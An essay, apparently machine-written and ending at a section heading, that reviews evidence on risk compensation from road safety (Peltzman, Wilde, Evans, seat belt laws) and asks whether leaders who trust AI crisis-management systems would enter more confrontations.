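# Risk compensation: the evidence from road safety and protective gear, and what it implies for leaders who use AI to manage crises

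## Risk compensation and the claim about leaders who rely on AI

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk when one feels better protected. The usual example is a driver whose new car has better brakes. The driver learns that the car stops in a shorter distance and begins to follow other cars more closely, trading some of the added safety for a quicker trip. Researchers have looked for the same pattern among people who wear seat belts, helmets and other protective gear, and after several decades they still disagree about how often it occurs and how much it matters.

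Gibson and Crooks (1938) described the idea in a footnote to *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving*, before most of the devices existed. They proposed that a driver senses the car's minimum stopping distance and the length of clear road ahead, and keeps the ratio between the two constant. Better brakes, they wrote, "will not in themselves make driving the automobile any safer". To illustrate with invented numbers, a car needs 40 metres to stop and its driver likes to have 60 metres clear. If new brakes cut the stopping distance to 30 metres, the driver is now content with 45 metres of clear road, and the spare room shrinks from 20 metres to 15.

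*User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (Evans, 1991) quotes a sensible reply that the British statistician Smeed gave in 1949 to the complaint that better roads only make people drive faster. Smeed granted that there would nearly always be some tendency of this sort, but he saw no reason why it should always bring the number of accidents back to exactly what it would have been without the improvement. Much of the argument since then has been about how far the tendency falls short of cancelling the whole safety benefit.

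### Direct and indirect effects

To follow that argument, one has to separate two effects of a new safety device. The direct effect is what the device would do if everyone behaved as before. A seat belt makes each crash less harmful to the person wearing it but doesn't change the number of crashes. Better brakes prevent some crashes at the same speed and following distance. Engineers can estimate direct effects on a test track. The indirect effect is the result of people changing how they drive, and track tests with hired drivers reveal little about it.

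Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, a literature review from Hasselt University in Belgium, opens by asking whether airbags that cut the risk of injury by 25 per cent, for crashes of a given number and severity, will also cut the death rate by 25 per cent. That depends on how drivers respond. If 100 people a year die in some group of cars, and airbags would save 25 of them if nobody drove differently, deaths should fall to 75. If they fall only to 85, 10 of the 25 expected savings have been lost because behaviour changed. That share, 40 per cent, is called the offset, and drivers in this case are still safer than before even though they compensated. If deaths stay at 100, the offset is 100 per cent. If deaths rise above 100, the airbags have done net harm, but most people who believe in risk compensation have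 a much weaker effect in mind.

Counting only the people in the car can hide part of the indirect effect. Seat belts don't protect non-occupants, such as pedestrians and cyclists, so if belted drivers go faster, they put these people in more danger. A seat belt law could therefore reduce driver deaths but increase pedestrian deaths, and look like a success or a failure depending on who is counted.

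People also adjust their behaviour to how much they think a device protects them, which may differ from how much it does. Evans gives the example of the steel beams that manufacturers put inside car doors to protect passengers in a side impact. Most drivers don't know the beams are there, so they can hardly drive differently because of them, and the beams should provide nearly all of their direct benefit. When everyone trusts a device that does very little, however, there is almost no protection to offset the extra risk they take. Vrolix describes a model by Klebelsberg based on this gap between objective and subjective safety, or more plainly, between actual effectiveness (how much a device reduces harm) and believed effectiveness (how much its user thinks it does).

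Risk compensation can be reasonable. David Henderson, an economist writing for Econlib, points out that driving harder benefits the driver, if only by saving time, and that a count of deaths and injuries leaves this benefit out. He also describes driving more carefully when protection was reduced. On a family trip his daughter, then about seven, asked to take off her seat belt to reach a book in the back of the car. Her parents agreed, and Henderson slowed from 65 or 70 miles an hour to 55 and watched the road more closely while she was unbelted. An anecdote proves nothing about drivers in general, but readers who find the idea far-fetched can usually imagine doing the same.

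### Strong and weak versions

Writers use several terms for these effects loosely. This matters because some of the terms imply much stronger claims than others.

The mildest of these ideas is behavioural adaptation, which covers any change in behaviour after a safety measure, towards more risk or less. An expert group of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reviewed the subject under that name in *Behavioural Adaptations to Changes in the Road Transport System* (1990). A driver who drives more gently because the click of the seat belt is a reminder that crashes happen shows behavioural adaptation, but not risk compensation. Risk compensation is the narrower idea that people take more risk because they feel safer. Hedlund, in a lecture to an injury-prevention conference in New Delhi, described it as people "using up" their added safety through riskier actions.

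Evans dislikes the term "risk compensation" because it builds an explanation into the name of the change. An observer can see that drivers with some device go faster, but the claim that they do so because they feel protected needs its own evidence. They might be in a hurry, or they might be the sort of people who buy that device. Evans prefers the neutral phrase "human behavior feedback". The more familiar name has stuck, but his distinction between the change and its cause applies to every kind of evidence.

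The Peltzman effect occurs when risk compensation cancels part or all of a safety rule's expected benefit, counting any harm shifted to other people. It is named after Sam Peltzman, a Chicago economist who concluded in a 1975 paper that the first American car-safety rules had not lowered road deaths at all. Henderson says the loss need not be total, though people who have heard of the effect often assume it always is, and compares the effect with the law of demand. When a product's price falls, people buy more of it, but not necessarily so much more that they spend as much as before. Likewise, when crashes become less deadly, people may drive faster, but not necessarily so much faster that as many die as before.

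In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Chicago Booth Review, 2016), Peltzman called the view that he opposes seat belts ridiculous: "I never say you shouldn't wear a seat belt." He said that a rule forbids people to do something they want to do but doesn't stop them wanting to do it, so we should expect some offsetting behaviour from any regulation. He also called his 1975 paper "primitive" and said he would send it back to an undergraduate who handed it in today. By his account, his critics accept the basic theory but dispute the size of the response in particular cases.

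That is mostly fair, but an argument over whether the offset is 10 per cent or 60 per cent assumes that there is one. Evans agrees that the size of the effect is what matters, but he includes its direction in that. For some measures, he thinks it is an open question whether people become less careful or more careful.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed a much bolder theory, risk homeostasis, in which people hold to a target level of risk, so that compensation is complete in the long run. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, Wilde (1982) argued that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk a population is willing to take. *Accident Models* (2011), in the International Labour Organization (ILO) Encyclopaedia, compares the process to a thermostat. If someone opens a window on a cold day, the heating works harder until the room is back at the set temperature, and only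 turning the dial changes the temperature for good. It also imagines a cigarette that kills half as often as an ordinary one. If smokers want to be exactly as healthy as before, they will smoke twice as many. On this theory, better brakes and wider roads cannot lower the accident rate for long, but rewards for accident-free driving might, because they change how much risk people want to take.

Wilde's own usage has blurred the line between his theory and the milder one. In *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, a rebuttal, O'Neill and Williams, two researchers at an American road-safety institute, quote him describing risk homeostasis as "also known as" risk compensation. The two theories differ, because one can accept that people compensate somewhat and still reject risk homeostasis altogether. Treating them as the same would make every driver who follows a little too closely count as support for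 a theory in which safety devices achieve nothing lasting.

### Moral hazard and automation complacency

Two neighbouring ideas also predict that protection will make people less safe, by different routes.

Moral hazard is taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss. In Vrolix's example, a driver whose car insurer will pay for a dent has less reason to avoid one, although insurance protects neither the car nor the driver from physical harm. A seat belt reduces the driver's own injury without shifting any of the loss to someone else. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening*, an article about search engines that might detect illness, treats moral hazard as another name for risk compensation. For many purposes that is harmless, but the difference matters when choosing a remedy. An insurer can make the driver pay the first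 part of every claim, but there is no similar way to give the driver back part of the injury that a belt prevents.

Automation complacency means paying less attention to a task because one trusts a machine to do it. Unlike risk compensation, it doesn't involve choosing to take more risk. According to *DEV* (2025), a paper on adjusting a car's automation to the state of its driver, some driving-automation features reduce the driver's work so much that the driver disengages from driving entirely. Such a driver may keep the same speed and lane as before, and may never have decided to pay less attention. A driver who follows the car in front more closely because of better brakes is still paying attention, but has chosen to take more risk. Both may crash more often than an engineer expected, but an alarm that alerts inattentive drivers would do little for the second driver.

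### Crises, escalation and AI systems

The same question applies to heads of government. A crisis here means a confrontation between states in which leaders see a raised chance of war and have little time to decide. Escalation is any step that makes the confrontation more violent or wider, such as using heavier weapons, committing more forces, opening a new front or drawing in another country. AI-assisted crisis management means using AI systems for warning, advice, signalling or control of forces during a crisis.

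The tasks are quite different. A warning system might search satellite images and radio traffic for signs that the other side is preparing to attack. A forecasting system might estimate how an opponent would respond to a blockade or a limited strike. An advisory system might draft options for a leader, with the likely drawbacks of each. A control system might keep forces within limits, for instance by stopping a drone from firing outside an area the leader has approved. Control over forces is the most like a brake, because it acts after the leader has decided, while the other three inform the decision.

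Strategists in the United States and China already expect AI to help them make better and faster decisions in a conflict, according to a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The brief warns that technical failures could lead to three kinds of escalation. Escalation could be accidental if a military operation that uses AI, or interferes with an opponent's AI, sets off unforeseen failures. It could be inadvertent if a badly trained or insecure system feeds false information to people who act on it. It could be deliberate if a government discovers that one of its AI systems is compromised, no longer trusts that its critical capabilities will survive, and decides to act first when war looks imminent.

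In all of these cases, a machine has gone wrong or someone has tampered with it. Risk compensation could cause trouble even if the warning is accurate, the forecast is sound and the drones work as intended. It would start from a belief in containment, meaning that a leader expects AI systems to stop a confrontation from growing into a wider war and so feels able to take more risk. A president compensates, for example, by ordering a naval blockade that he would not have ordered without such systems. This differs from complacency, as when an officer stops checking a system's alerts because they have always been right. An inquiry after a war might find both and would need to distinguish them.

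### The claim

The claim to be tested is that leaders who believe AI systems will keep a confrontation contained will enter more confrontations, or more intense ones, than they otherwise would. The added danger may offset some or all of the safety the systems provide.

Even if the first sentence is true, the effect described in the second could be small. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 4 in every 100 confrontations grow into a war, and that AI systems halve this to 2. If leaders respond by entering 110 confrontations instead of 100, the expected number of wars is 2.2, slightly more than 2 but far fewer than 4. If they enter 200, the expected number returns to 4, which cancels the gain. Break-even effectiveness is the smallest actual reduction in harm per risky act that offsets the extra risky acts. For leaders who double their confrontations, it is one half.

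Now let the leaders be wrong about the systems. They believe that the danger of each confrontation has halved, and they double the number on the strength of that belief, but the systems have really cut the danger only from 4 in 100 to 3. The result is 6 wars where there used to be 4. CSET says that nobody can guarantee that an AI system will behave exactly as intended or give the right answer, and that leaders should learn the flaws of the systems they rely on as well as the strengths. The arithmetic gives a further reason for the advice, since the worst case here comes from a system that works, though less well than its users suppose. (Sharper confrontations complicate the sum, because each may then be more dangerous than the ones it is compared with.)

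The argument rests on an analogy between people in cars and people in government, and the analogy may be a poor one. The evidence on individuals comes first because researchers there have had devices to observe and injuries to count. It runs from formal models through road-death statistics and drivers' behaviour to experiments with protective gear. The evidence on states follows, covering the record of those that had some strong protection and the crisis simulations in which players or models had AI advice. The condition-by-condition comparison of the driver and the head of government comes last because it depends on both sets of evidence.

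## What the models of risk-taking predict

Peltzman's 1975 paper models a driver who decides how hard to drive. He called this driving intensity, and it covers speed, quick starts, overtaking and anything else that makes a trip faster or more fun but a crash more likely. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a chapter in an online economics textbook, quotes his description of the trade-off: "More speed, thrills, etc., can be obtained only by forgoing some safety."

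### Peltzman's driver

In this model, driving with more intensity increases the harm a driver can expect. A seat belt makes that increase smaller because each crash does less damage, so the driver chooses more intensity. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz (2010), in *Beneficial safety decreases*, describe two opposing effects, a smaller loss from each accident and a higher chance of having one because people hurry. The theory predicts that intensity will rise but not by how much, so we cannot use it to predict whether total harm will fall a lot, a little or not at all.

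LibreTexts repeats a thought experiment by the economist Armen Alchian, who proposed fitting every steering wheel with a spear pointed at the driver's heart. Most people agree that drivers would tailgate less. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, Evans similarly imagines a car packed with dynamite that would explode at the slightest bump, but he argues that people would drive it carefully because death would be a real possibility, whereas in ordinary driving it is a remote abstraction. If he is right, the spear example shows that drivers respond to danger but is a poor guide to how much they respond in ordinary driving.

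It is easy to build a version of the model in which the driver's response cancels the whole safety benefit. The LibreTexts chapter does this, perhaps by accident, and doesn't dwell on why. It measures accident risk x from 0 to 1 and sets driving intensity equal to S times x, where S stands for the car's safety features. The driver's satisfaction is (1 − x) times intensity. With S = 1, the driver chooses a risk of 50 per cent (the chapter uses absurdly high risks to keep its graphs legible). When S doubles, an engineer who assumes unchanged driving expects the risk to halve, but the driver doubles intensity and the risk stays at 50 per cent. This complete offset follows from the choice of formula, because satisfaction equals S times x(1 − x), which is highest at x = 0.5 whatever the value of S. The chapter acknowledges that nobody knows how many drivers have such preferences, and that only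 data can settle the size of the response.

### A worked example

A less rigid example, again with invented numbers, separates what a device does from what its user believes. Let s stand for driving intensity, e for actual effectiveness and ê for believed effectiveness. The driver chooses s to make the following sum as large as possible:

8s − 3s² − (1 − ê)s²

The 8s is the benefit of driving hard, mostly time saved. The 3s² covers costs that the device doesn't affect, such as fuel, strain and speeding fines. The last term is the injury the driver expects, based on how well they believe the device works. Crashes rise with s², so the injury the driver suffers on average is (1 − e)s², where e is how well the device actually works. The sum is largest at s = 4/(4 − ê), where a little more intensity adds as much cost as benefit.

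| Case | Believed effectiveness | Actual effectiveness | Intensity | Crashes, and harm to bystanders | Harm to driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Device works as well as the driver believes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.14 | 1.31 | 0.65 |
| Device works much less well than the driver believes | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.31 | 1.18 |
| Device works but the driver doesn't know about it | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

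When the device halves harm and the driver knows it, intensity rises by 14 per cent and crashes by 31 per cent. Harm to the driver falls to 0.65 instead of the 0.50 an engineer would forecast, an offset of 31 per cent. If the driver has the same belief but the device prevents only a tenth of the harm, the driver behaves the same way and is worse off than with no device.

Bystanders suffer 31 per cent more harm in both cases, since the device does not protect them. Suppose that before the device they suffered a quarter as much harm as the driver. With a device that works as believed, total harm falls from 1.25 to 0.98, whereas the engineer would have promised 0.75. Counting bystanders therefore raises the offset from 31 to 46 per cent.

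If the model is applied to a head of government, s becomes how hard the leader presses a confrontation and ê becomes the leader's belief that it can be contained. However, a rival government would respond to each move, and the model leaves this out because its bystander makes no choices.

The figure of 31 per cent depends heavily on the 3 in the formula. If the 3 becomes 9, and the 8 becomes 20 so that a driver with no device still chooses s = 1, the offset drops to 11 per cent. If they become 1 and 4, it rises to 78 per cent. If there are no costs that the device leaves unchanged, the driver doubles intensity, crashes quadruple and harm doubles, even though the driver is right about the device. So the offset should be small where fines, fuel and strain already restrain people, and large where fear of injury is almost the only restraint. Evans thinks the offset should be small in ordinary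 driving, where he believes the prospect of a $20 fine controls speed more than the link between speed and death does. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offset in time-series evidence, though the engineering benefits appeared to far outweigh it.

Evans also finds it implausible that drivers calculate in this way. He describes people leaving work, waiting for lifts that are slower than the stairs and ambling to their cars, and he doubts that they start trading seconds against the risk of death once they are behind the wheel. He mentions an August survey in Kuwait in which 30 per cent of car occupants were just driving around to keep cool. These examples count against models in which time saved is the only reward for speed. They count less against Peltzman's model, because he included thrills in intensity and because the response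 needs no conscious arithmetic. A driver who merely feels a little less nervous in a solid car would behave much as a calculating driver would.

### Break-even effectiveness

The worked example needs a formula for the driver's preferences, which nobody has in practice. Break-even effectiveness needs only one number, the growth in risky acts. Suppose that people used to perform n risky acts a year, each with an expected harm of h. A device cuts the harm per act by a share e, and people respond by performing a share g more of them. Total harm was nh and is now n(1 + g) × h(1 − e). The two are equal when (1 + g)(1 − e) = 1, which gives

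e = 1 − 1/(1 + g)

If risky acts grow by 30 per cent, the device has to prevent at least 23 per cent of the harm per act to leave people no worse off. If risky acts double, as the leaders' confrontations did, it has to prevent at least 50 per cent. The growth in risky acts, g, depends on how effective people believe the device is, while e is its actual effectiveness, so an overrated device can easily prevent too little harm to offset the extra risk. In the worked example, crashes grew by 31 per cent, so the device needed an actual effectiveness of about 23 per cent, but the weak device's was 10 per cent. The device does not protect bystanders, so e is zero for them and any growth in risky acts leaves them worse off.

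The formula assumes that the extra acts are no more dangerous than the old ones. If people start doing things they once considered too dangerous, the true threshold is higher.

Economists have disagreed about how easily a safety measure could do net harm. Viscusi studied a model close to Peltzman's and thought the conditions for net harm were difficult to meet, though he could imagine it happening if people misjudged the chance of an accident. In 1972 the US Food and Drug Administration required "child-proof" caps on medicine bottles, and the rate of fatal accidental poisonings among children then rose substantially. Viscusi estimated, as Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz report, that the rule led to 3,500 additional poisonings a year, fatal and non-fatal, among children under five from painkillers alone. A parent who takes the word "child-proof" literally may well leave the bottle within reach.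 The rise in poisonings after the rule doesn't prove that the caps caused them, but the mechanism is the one in the third row of the table.

Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz ask whether making things less safe could leave people better off. In their model, a person accepts some probability of harm in return for a chance of an advantage, such as arriving early, and each increase in risk adds less to that chance than the last. The person aims for the point at which more risk is no longer worth it. But people in the model underestimate risk, especially in the middle of the range, so someone who aims for a moderate risk takes more than intended. If a regulator makes the road a little worse, drivers may choose a lower risk that they judge more accurately, and gain more from the better judgement than they lose from the worse road. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz prove that this can happen, but not how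 often it does, and a regulator would need to know a great deal about drivers' errors before trying it.

### Evans's feedback parameter

Peltzman's model assumes that people respond to protection by taking more risk. Evans wanted a way of recording results that didn't assume this, and proposed

actual change in safety = (1 + f) × expected change in safety

where the expected change is the direct effect. If f = 0, people behaved as before. If f = −1, the whole benefit has gone. Between these two values the offset is simply f without its minus sign, so the driver whose device worked as well as believed has an f of −0.31. A positive f means that people became more careful and the measure did better than expected. Below −1, the measure made things worse, as with the overrated device in the example, for which f is about −2.8.

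Evans gathered 24 comparisons of this kind and found cases in every range. He and Herman ran an experiment in which a driver waiting at a junction on a private road decided whether to cross in front of an oncoming car. They set the waiting car to either normal or restricted acceleration. Normal acceleration added half a second to the safety margin, but drivers then accepted gaps that were 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up about three quarters of the gain. Herms found a much worse result in a study of pedestrian crossings. Over five years, cars hit 177 pedestrians in 400 painted crossings and 31 in 400 unpainted ones. After allowing for the number of people using each kind, the painted crossings were about twice as dangerous. Evans suspects that the paint made pedestrians feel safer even though drivers were no more careful. He may well be right, but the study counted injuries and did not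 measure how safe pedestrians felt.

The same equation applies to changes that should make driving more dangerous. People in a crash between two small cars are 2.35 times as likely to be killed or seriously injured as people in a crash between two large cars. Yet crashes between small cars produced 30 per cent fewer injuries and deaths, relative to the number of cars registered and allowing for drivers' ages. People may drive small cars more gently, or people who like speed may buy bigger ones.

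An inflated forecast can produce the same value of f as a real change in behaviour, which matters for the road statistics. If engineers claim that a belt will cut deaths by 50 per cent when it can cut them by only 35, f comes out at −0.3 even though no driver has changed anything.

### Wilde's thermostat

Wilde's theory, risk homeostasis, implies that f is −1 in the long run for nearly every safety device. In his account, people weigh the expected gains and losses from risky behaviour and the expected gains and losses from safe behaviour (Jackson, 1991, *A Simulated Driving Test of Wilde's Risk Homeostasis Theory*, a master's thesis from Simon Fraser University in Canada). Saving time is a gain from risky behaviour, and a repair bill is a loss. An insurance discount is a gain from safe behaviour, and the discomfort of a seat belt is a loss. Together these determine a target level of risk,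 which rises if the gains from speeding increase and falls if the losses from crashing increase.

Drivers then compare the risk they feel with their target and adjust their behavior until the two match, like the thermostat in the International Labour Organization's version of the theory. They learn of accidents late, so a new safety device may save lives for a while before they adjust to it. Wilde expressed the long-run result as an equation with no term for equipment such as belts or brakes. It is A = R × H × N, where A is the total accident loss, R the average target risk, H the average hours each person spends on the road and N the number of people. In an invented example, a million drivers who each spend 300 hours a year on the road and accept an average loss of $2 an hour will lose $600 million a year.

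Peltzman's driver, like Wilde's, weighs costs and benefits. If Wilde's target level of risk comes out of such a weighing, a device that makes crashes less harmful changes one of the four things being weighed, and it isn't clear why the target should stay the same. Wilde's theory requires a constant level of risk, which is only one of many possible outcomes in Peltzman's model.

To refute the theory, one would have to find a lasting fall in accident losses per person and per hour after a measure that didn't change people's appetite for risk. However, as Vrolix notes, Wilde didn't explain how to measure the target level of risk, so a defender can attribute any lasting fall to a lower target. Jackson lists other defences. A lower death rate doesn't refute the theory by itself, because A includes every kind of accident and its cost, and a lower rate per kilometre doesn't because the theory concerns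 hours. The ILO Encyclopaedia extends the theory beyond accidents. In its example of a safer cigarette, more people smoke and more die of it, but they give up other unhealthy habits and the overall death rate from how people live stays about the same. A researcher who studied only smokers, or only drivers, could therefore never rule out an offsetting change elsewhere.

### The Swedish switch and the long fall in road deaths

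Supporters of risk homeostasis often cite Sweden's change from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967. The change affected 8 million people and 2 million motor vehicles, according to Baldwin's *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, a contemporary account from the US Bureau of Public Roads. Deaths and injuries dropped sharply, even though drivers were having to unlearn old habits, and according to Vrolix accident rates took about a year to return to their old level. Iceland also saw a substantial drop in deaths when it made the same change. Wilde argues that drivers felt in greater danger than they were willing to accept, so they took more care, then relaxed as they got used to the new arrangement.

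That is a reasonable account of the episode, but other theories explain it equally well. In the worked example, if drivers believe each crash has become 50 per cent more harmful when nothing has changed, ê is −0.5, intensity falls to 0.89 and harm drops by 21 per cent, without any target or thermostat. When the false belief fades, harm returns to 1. A constant target also does not by itself explain why deaths fell below their old level, so Wilde too has to say that drivers overestimated the danger.

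Sweden also had safeguards besides drivers' fear. An eyewitness account in the Adam Smith Institute's *When Sweden switched driving lanes* describes cars crawling at 15 miles an hour with their headlights on, while uniformed teenagers directed traffic at junctions with large flags. It reports that motor insurance claims fell by 40 per cent at first and that accidents were back at their previous level within six weeks, much sooner than the year given in Vrolix. The switch is good evidence that people can become more careful when they feel less safe, but it can't show that they aim for a constant level of risk. Driving on the right is presumably about as dangerous as driving on the left, so any theory would predict that accidents would return to normal once people got used to the change.

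The long fall in road deaths is much harder for Wilde to explain. In 12 industrialised countries, deaths per kilometre fell by 4 to 10 per cent a year from the late 1960s to the late 1980s, according to Science Serving Society, the website that carries Evans's work. Over twenty years, a fall of 4 per cent a year cuts deaths per kilometre by more than half, and a fall of 10 per cent a year cuts them by nearly nine tenths.

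Evans's American figures make it very hard to believe that faster travel has kept the risk per hour constant, as a defender might argue. Deaths per unit of distance were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988, so average travel speeds would have had to rise more than tenfold for deaths per hour to stay the same. Allowing for non-fatal accidents changes the comparison somewhat, but Evans sees no conceivable correction that would close the gap. In *Road-accident data*, Shannon pointed out problems in Wilde's analysis of American figures and then ran a related test on British ones, which Evans counts among the refutations. Evans adds that the risk within one trip is far higher at junctions than between them. Drivers know this but cannot even out the risk, just as pilots cannot make landing as safe as cruising.

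Wilde is left with the claim that people's target risk itself fell over those decades. Nobody can disprove that without an independent measure of the target, which is largely why Evans lost patience with the theory. By 1991 he was comparing a special journal issue on it to one on whether the earth is flat.

The same kind of statistics can't establish partial compensation. LibreTexts reports that American deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.17 in 2017, and argues that they should have fallen much further because cars became so much safer. It attributes the shortfall to harder driving. That conclusion requires knowing how far deaths would have fallen if people had driven as before, and the chapter also mentions that phones may have pushed the rate up after 2014. The long fall shows that f is not −1, but not whether it is −0.4 or zero.

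### A test in a driving simulator

Jackson tried to avoid these problems by varying the penalty for an accident himself. He put 24 students, 13 men and 11 women, into the cabin of a Chevrolet in front of a screen. After a practice run, each drove four ten-minute sessions, covering every combination of two accident penalties (50 cents or $2) and two speed limits (40 or 60 kilometres an hour). He told half the students that they had a one-in-four chance of a speed check, with a speeding fine of $1 or $2 depending on their speed. He told the others that a check was certain and the fine was $1 or $4. He also promised everyone 5 cents for each second by which they beat the average time. He never checked anyone's speed, and the bonuses he paid were fixed in advance.

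If Wilde was right, the higher penalty should lower the target risk and therefore the number of accidents. The lower speed limit restricts one behaviour without changing how much risk people want, so it should not affect the number of accidents. Both predictions held. Accidents fell by about half when the penalty rose to $2. The lower limit slowed people down, especially those who faced the heavier fines, but Jackson found no significant difference in accidents between the limits.

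The result supports Wilde's theory less than it seems to. Peltzman's driver would also have fewer accidents if they cost more, so the halving doesn't favour either theory. Only the speed-limit result separates Wilde's theory from its rivals, and finding no difference among 24 people is poor evidence that there was none. Running a red light or crossing the centre line three times also counted as an "accident", and these may not depend much on whether the limit is 40 or 60.

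The drivers also reduced their accidents by less than the theory seemed to require. The penalty had quadrupled, so to keep their expected losses constant they should have cut their accidents to a quarter, but they cut them only to a half. Jackson suggests that people also wanted to avoid accidents out of pride, so the total penalty, including hurt pride, would have risen less than fourfold. He also argues that the theory may not require constant losses once we account for the bonus. Saving ten seconds earned 50 cents. If that meant one extra accident, the driver broke even under the low penalty and lost $1.50 under the high one, so it made sense to drive more slowly. This is a fair defence, but it makes the simulated driver very hard to distinguish from the driver in Peltzman's model.

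Simulators also leave out much of the range of responses to risk that Wilde had in mind. Hoyes, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, says people could restore their target risk by changing how they drive, switching to another form of transport or avoiding the journey. Earlier simulator studies had looked only at changes in driving, and Jackson's students also couldn't switch transport or avoid the journey.

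## Seat belt laws in the road death statistics

In the mid to late 1960s the US government made several safety features compulsory in new cars. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), a book chapter on economists from the University of California, Los Angeles, lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that 20 per cent more people would die on the roads each year without such devices. Peltzman examined the national death figures and concluded that the devices had saved hardly any lives.

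### Peltzman's forecast

Peltzman had to estimate what the US road death rate would have been if the government had not regulated car design. He based the estimate on how road deaths had varied with economic and other conditions over time, then compared it with the actual rate. If the rules had saved lives, the actual rate should have been lower. Peltzman told Chicago Booth Review that his research assistant couldn't find any benefit.

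Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forecast without the devices is 60,000 deaths a year. If the engineers are right that deaths would be 20 per cent higher without the devices, 50,000 people should die with them. An actual count of 50,000 would mean no offset, and a count of 60,000 would mean a complete one. Peltzman found a nearly complete offset. He also found that fewer car occupants died but more pedestrians did, and that there were more non-fatal accidents. He thought this was what one should expect from drivers who respond sensibly to better protection.

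Peltzman's most confident finding in the 1975 paper, in a sentence quoted in the Fraser Institute chapter, was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". He was more cautious about drivers. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a monograph from the same year, Peltzman (1975) called the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking. One could accept either claim without the other. Regulation might fail to reduce deaths because the devices were poor, and drivers might take somewhat more risk while the devices still saved lives.

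Peltzman later remembered the result slightly differently. In the 2016 interview he said the rules caused more accidents but made them less harmful, so the number of drivers killed stayed the same. In the 1975 version, fewer occupants died but more pedestrians did. The 1975 version is easier to check, because riskier driving would show up as more deaths among people the new equipment did not protect.

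All of this depends on the forecast. If deaths would have risen to 70,000 without the devices, for some reason missing from the equation, an actual count of 60,000 means the devices saved 10,000 lives.

### Attacks on the forecast

*Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976) consists of Joksch's attack on Peltzman's equations and Peltzman's reply, published in the same issue of *Accident Analysis & Prevention*. Joksch thought that some of the variables were arbitrary, that others moved together (which makes their separate effects hard to tell apart), and that important factors were missing. He rebuilt the equations and found them unstable, so he considered them useless for prediction. Peltzman's comparisons between places disagreed with his comparisons over time on important factors, and his conclusions about young drivers did not match their actual involvement in accidents.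 Joksch also built a mock trend model of pedestrian deaths to show how easily such models can mislead.

These objections are serious, but they don't show that the rules worked, because an unreliable forecast can be too high as easily as too low. Peltzman himself later called the study primitive but still stood by the theory behind it.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, went further and claimed that better analysis reversed the result. He objected to Peltzman's use of broad death rates that combined different road users. If the number of motorcycles doubles, for example, more motorcyclists will die even if car drivers behave exactly as before, and a model that ignores the growth in motorcycling will wrongly attribute the extra deaths to how people drive cars. Robertson changed the model to account for the involvement of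 cars and motorcycles and removed measures he thought distorted the results. The revised model suggested that regulation had reduced deaths. He concluded that regulation had not affected pedestrians and that helmet laws had reduced deaths among motorcyclists.

Robertson later studied individual vehicles instead of national trends. *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. After allowing for vehicle type and age, he estimated that the federal standards prevented 37,000 deaths in those four years, or about 9,000 a year. Cars built to the standards also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, the opposite of what Peltzman had found.

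That is much better evidence than a forecast from national trends, though I would not treat it as decisive on behaviour.

By the late 1970s every car built before the rules was fairly old, and people who drive old cars may differ from people who drive new ones. The dual brakes may also have helped drivers stop before hitting someone, in which case pedestrian collisions could have fallen even while drivers took more risk.

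Two economic studies from the 1980s also found a smaller offset than Peltzman did. Crandall and Graham found that it was much smaller than the engineering benefit, and they thought policy makers should care mainly about the size of the offset. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset.

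### Counting the people outside the car

New York began requiring people to wear seat belts in December 1984, and by the end of 1997 every other state except New Hampshire had a similar law. These laws gave researchers a cleaner test of risk compensation than the design rules of the 1960s, because most cars already had belts and the laws did not change other parts of the car, such as the brakes or the windscreen.

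Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, so if more people wear belts and more pedestrians then die, drivers have probably become less careful. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, applied this reasoning, called the non-occupant test, to the American laws.

Some of their figures indicate roughly how large a rise to look for. They cite laboratory evidence that belts prevent 40 to 50 per cent of deaths among front-seat occupants in a crash. They also estimate that a law raises belt use by about 22 percentage points under primary enforcement, where police can stop a driver just for being unbelted, and by about 11 points under secondary enforcement, where police must first stop the driver for something else.

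If a seat belt prevents 45 per cent of deaths and 30 per cent of people in a state wore one before the law, there would be 86.5 deaths for every 100 that would occur with nobody belted. After a primary law raises use to 52 per cent, there should be 76.6, a fall of 11 per cent. To cancel that fall, drivers would have to crash about 13 per cent more often, and if the extra crashes were like the old ones, non-occupant deaths would also rise by 13 per cent. If extra crashes cancelled only a third of the benefit, the rise in non-occupant deaths would be about 4 per cent, which is much harder to detect.

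Cohen and Einav report that Harvey and Durbin (1986), who studied the British seat belt law, and Evans and Graham (1991), who studied American states, did find significant increases in non-occupant deaths. (This is not the Evans who proposed the feedback parameter.) Asch and colleagues (1991) found that New Jersey had fewer deaths per accident after its law but significantly more accidents. Garbacz found little offset in 1985, but in several later studies by Garbacz, belt use either made no significant difference or was associated with more deaths, both inside and outside cars.

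The British study covered one country and one change in the law, so the law's effect was hard to separate from that of a publicity campaign or any other change at about the same time. Evans and Graham could compare states, but only from 1984 to 1987, and they had no figures for how many people wore belts.

### Why belts can look deadly

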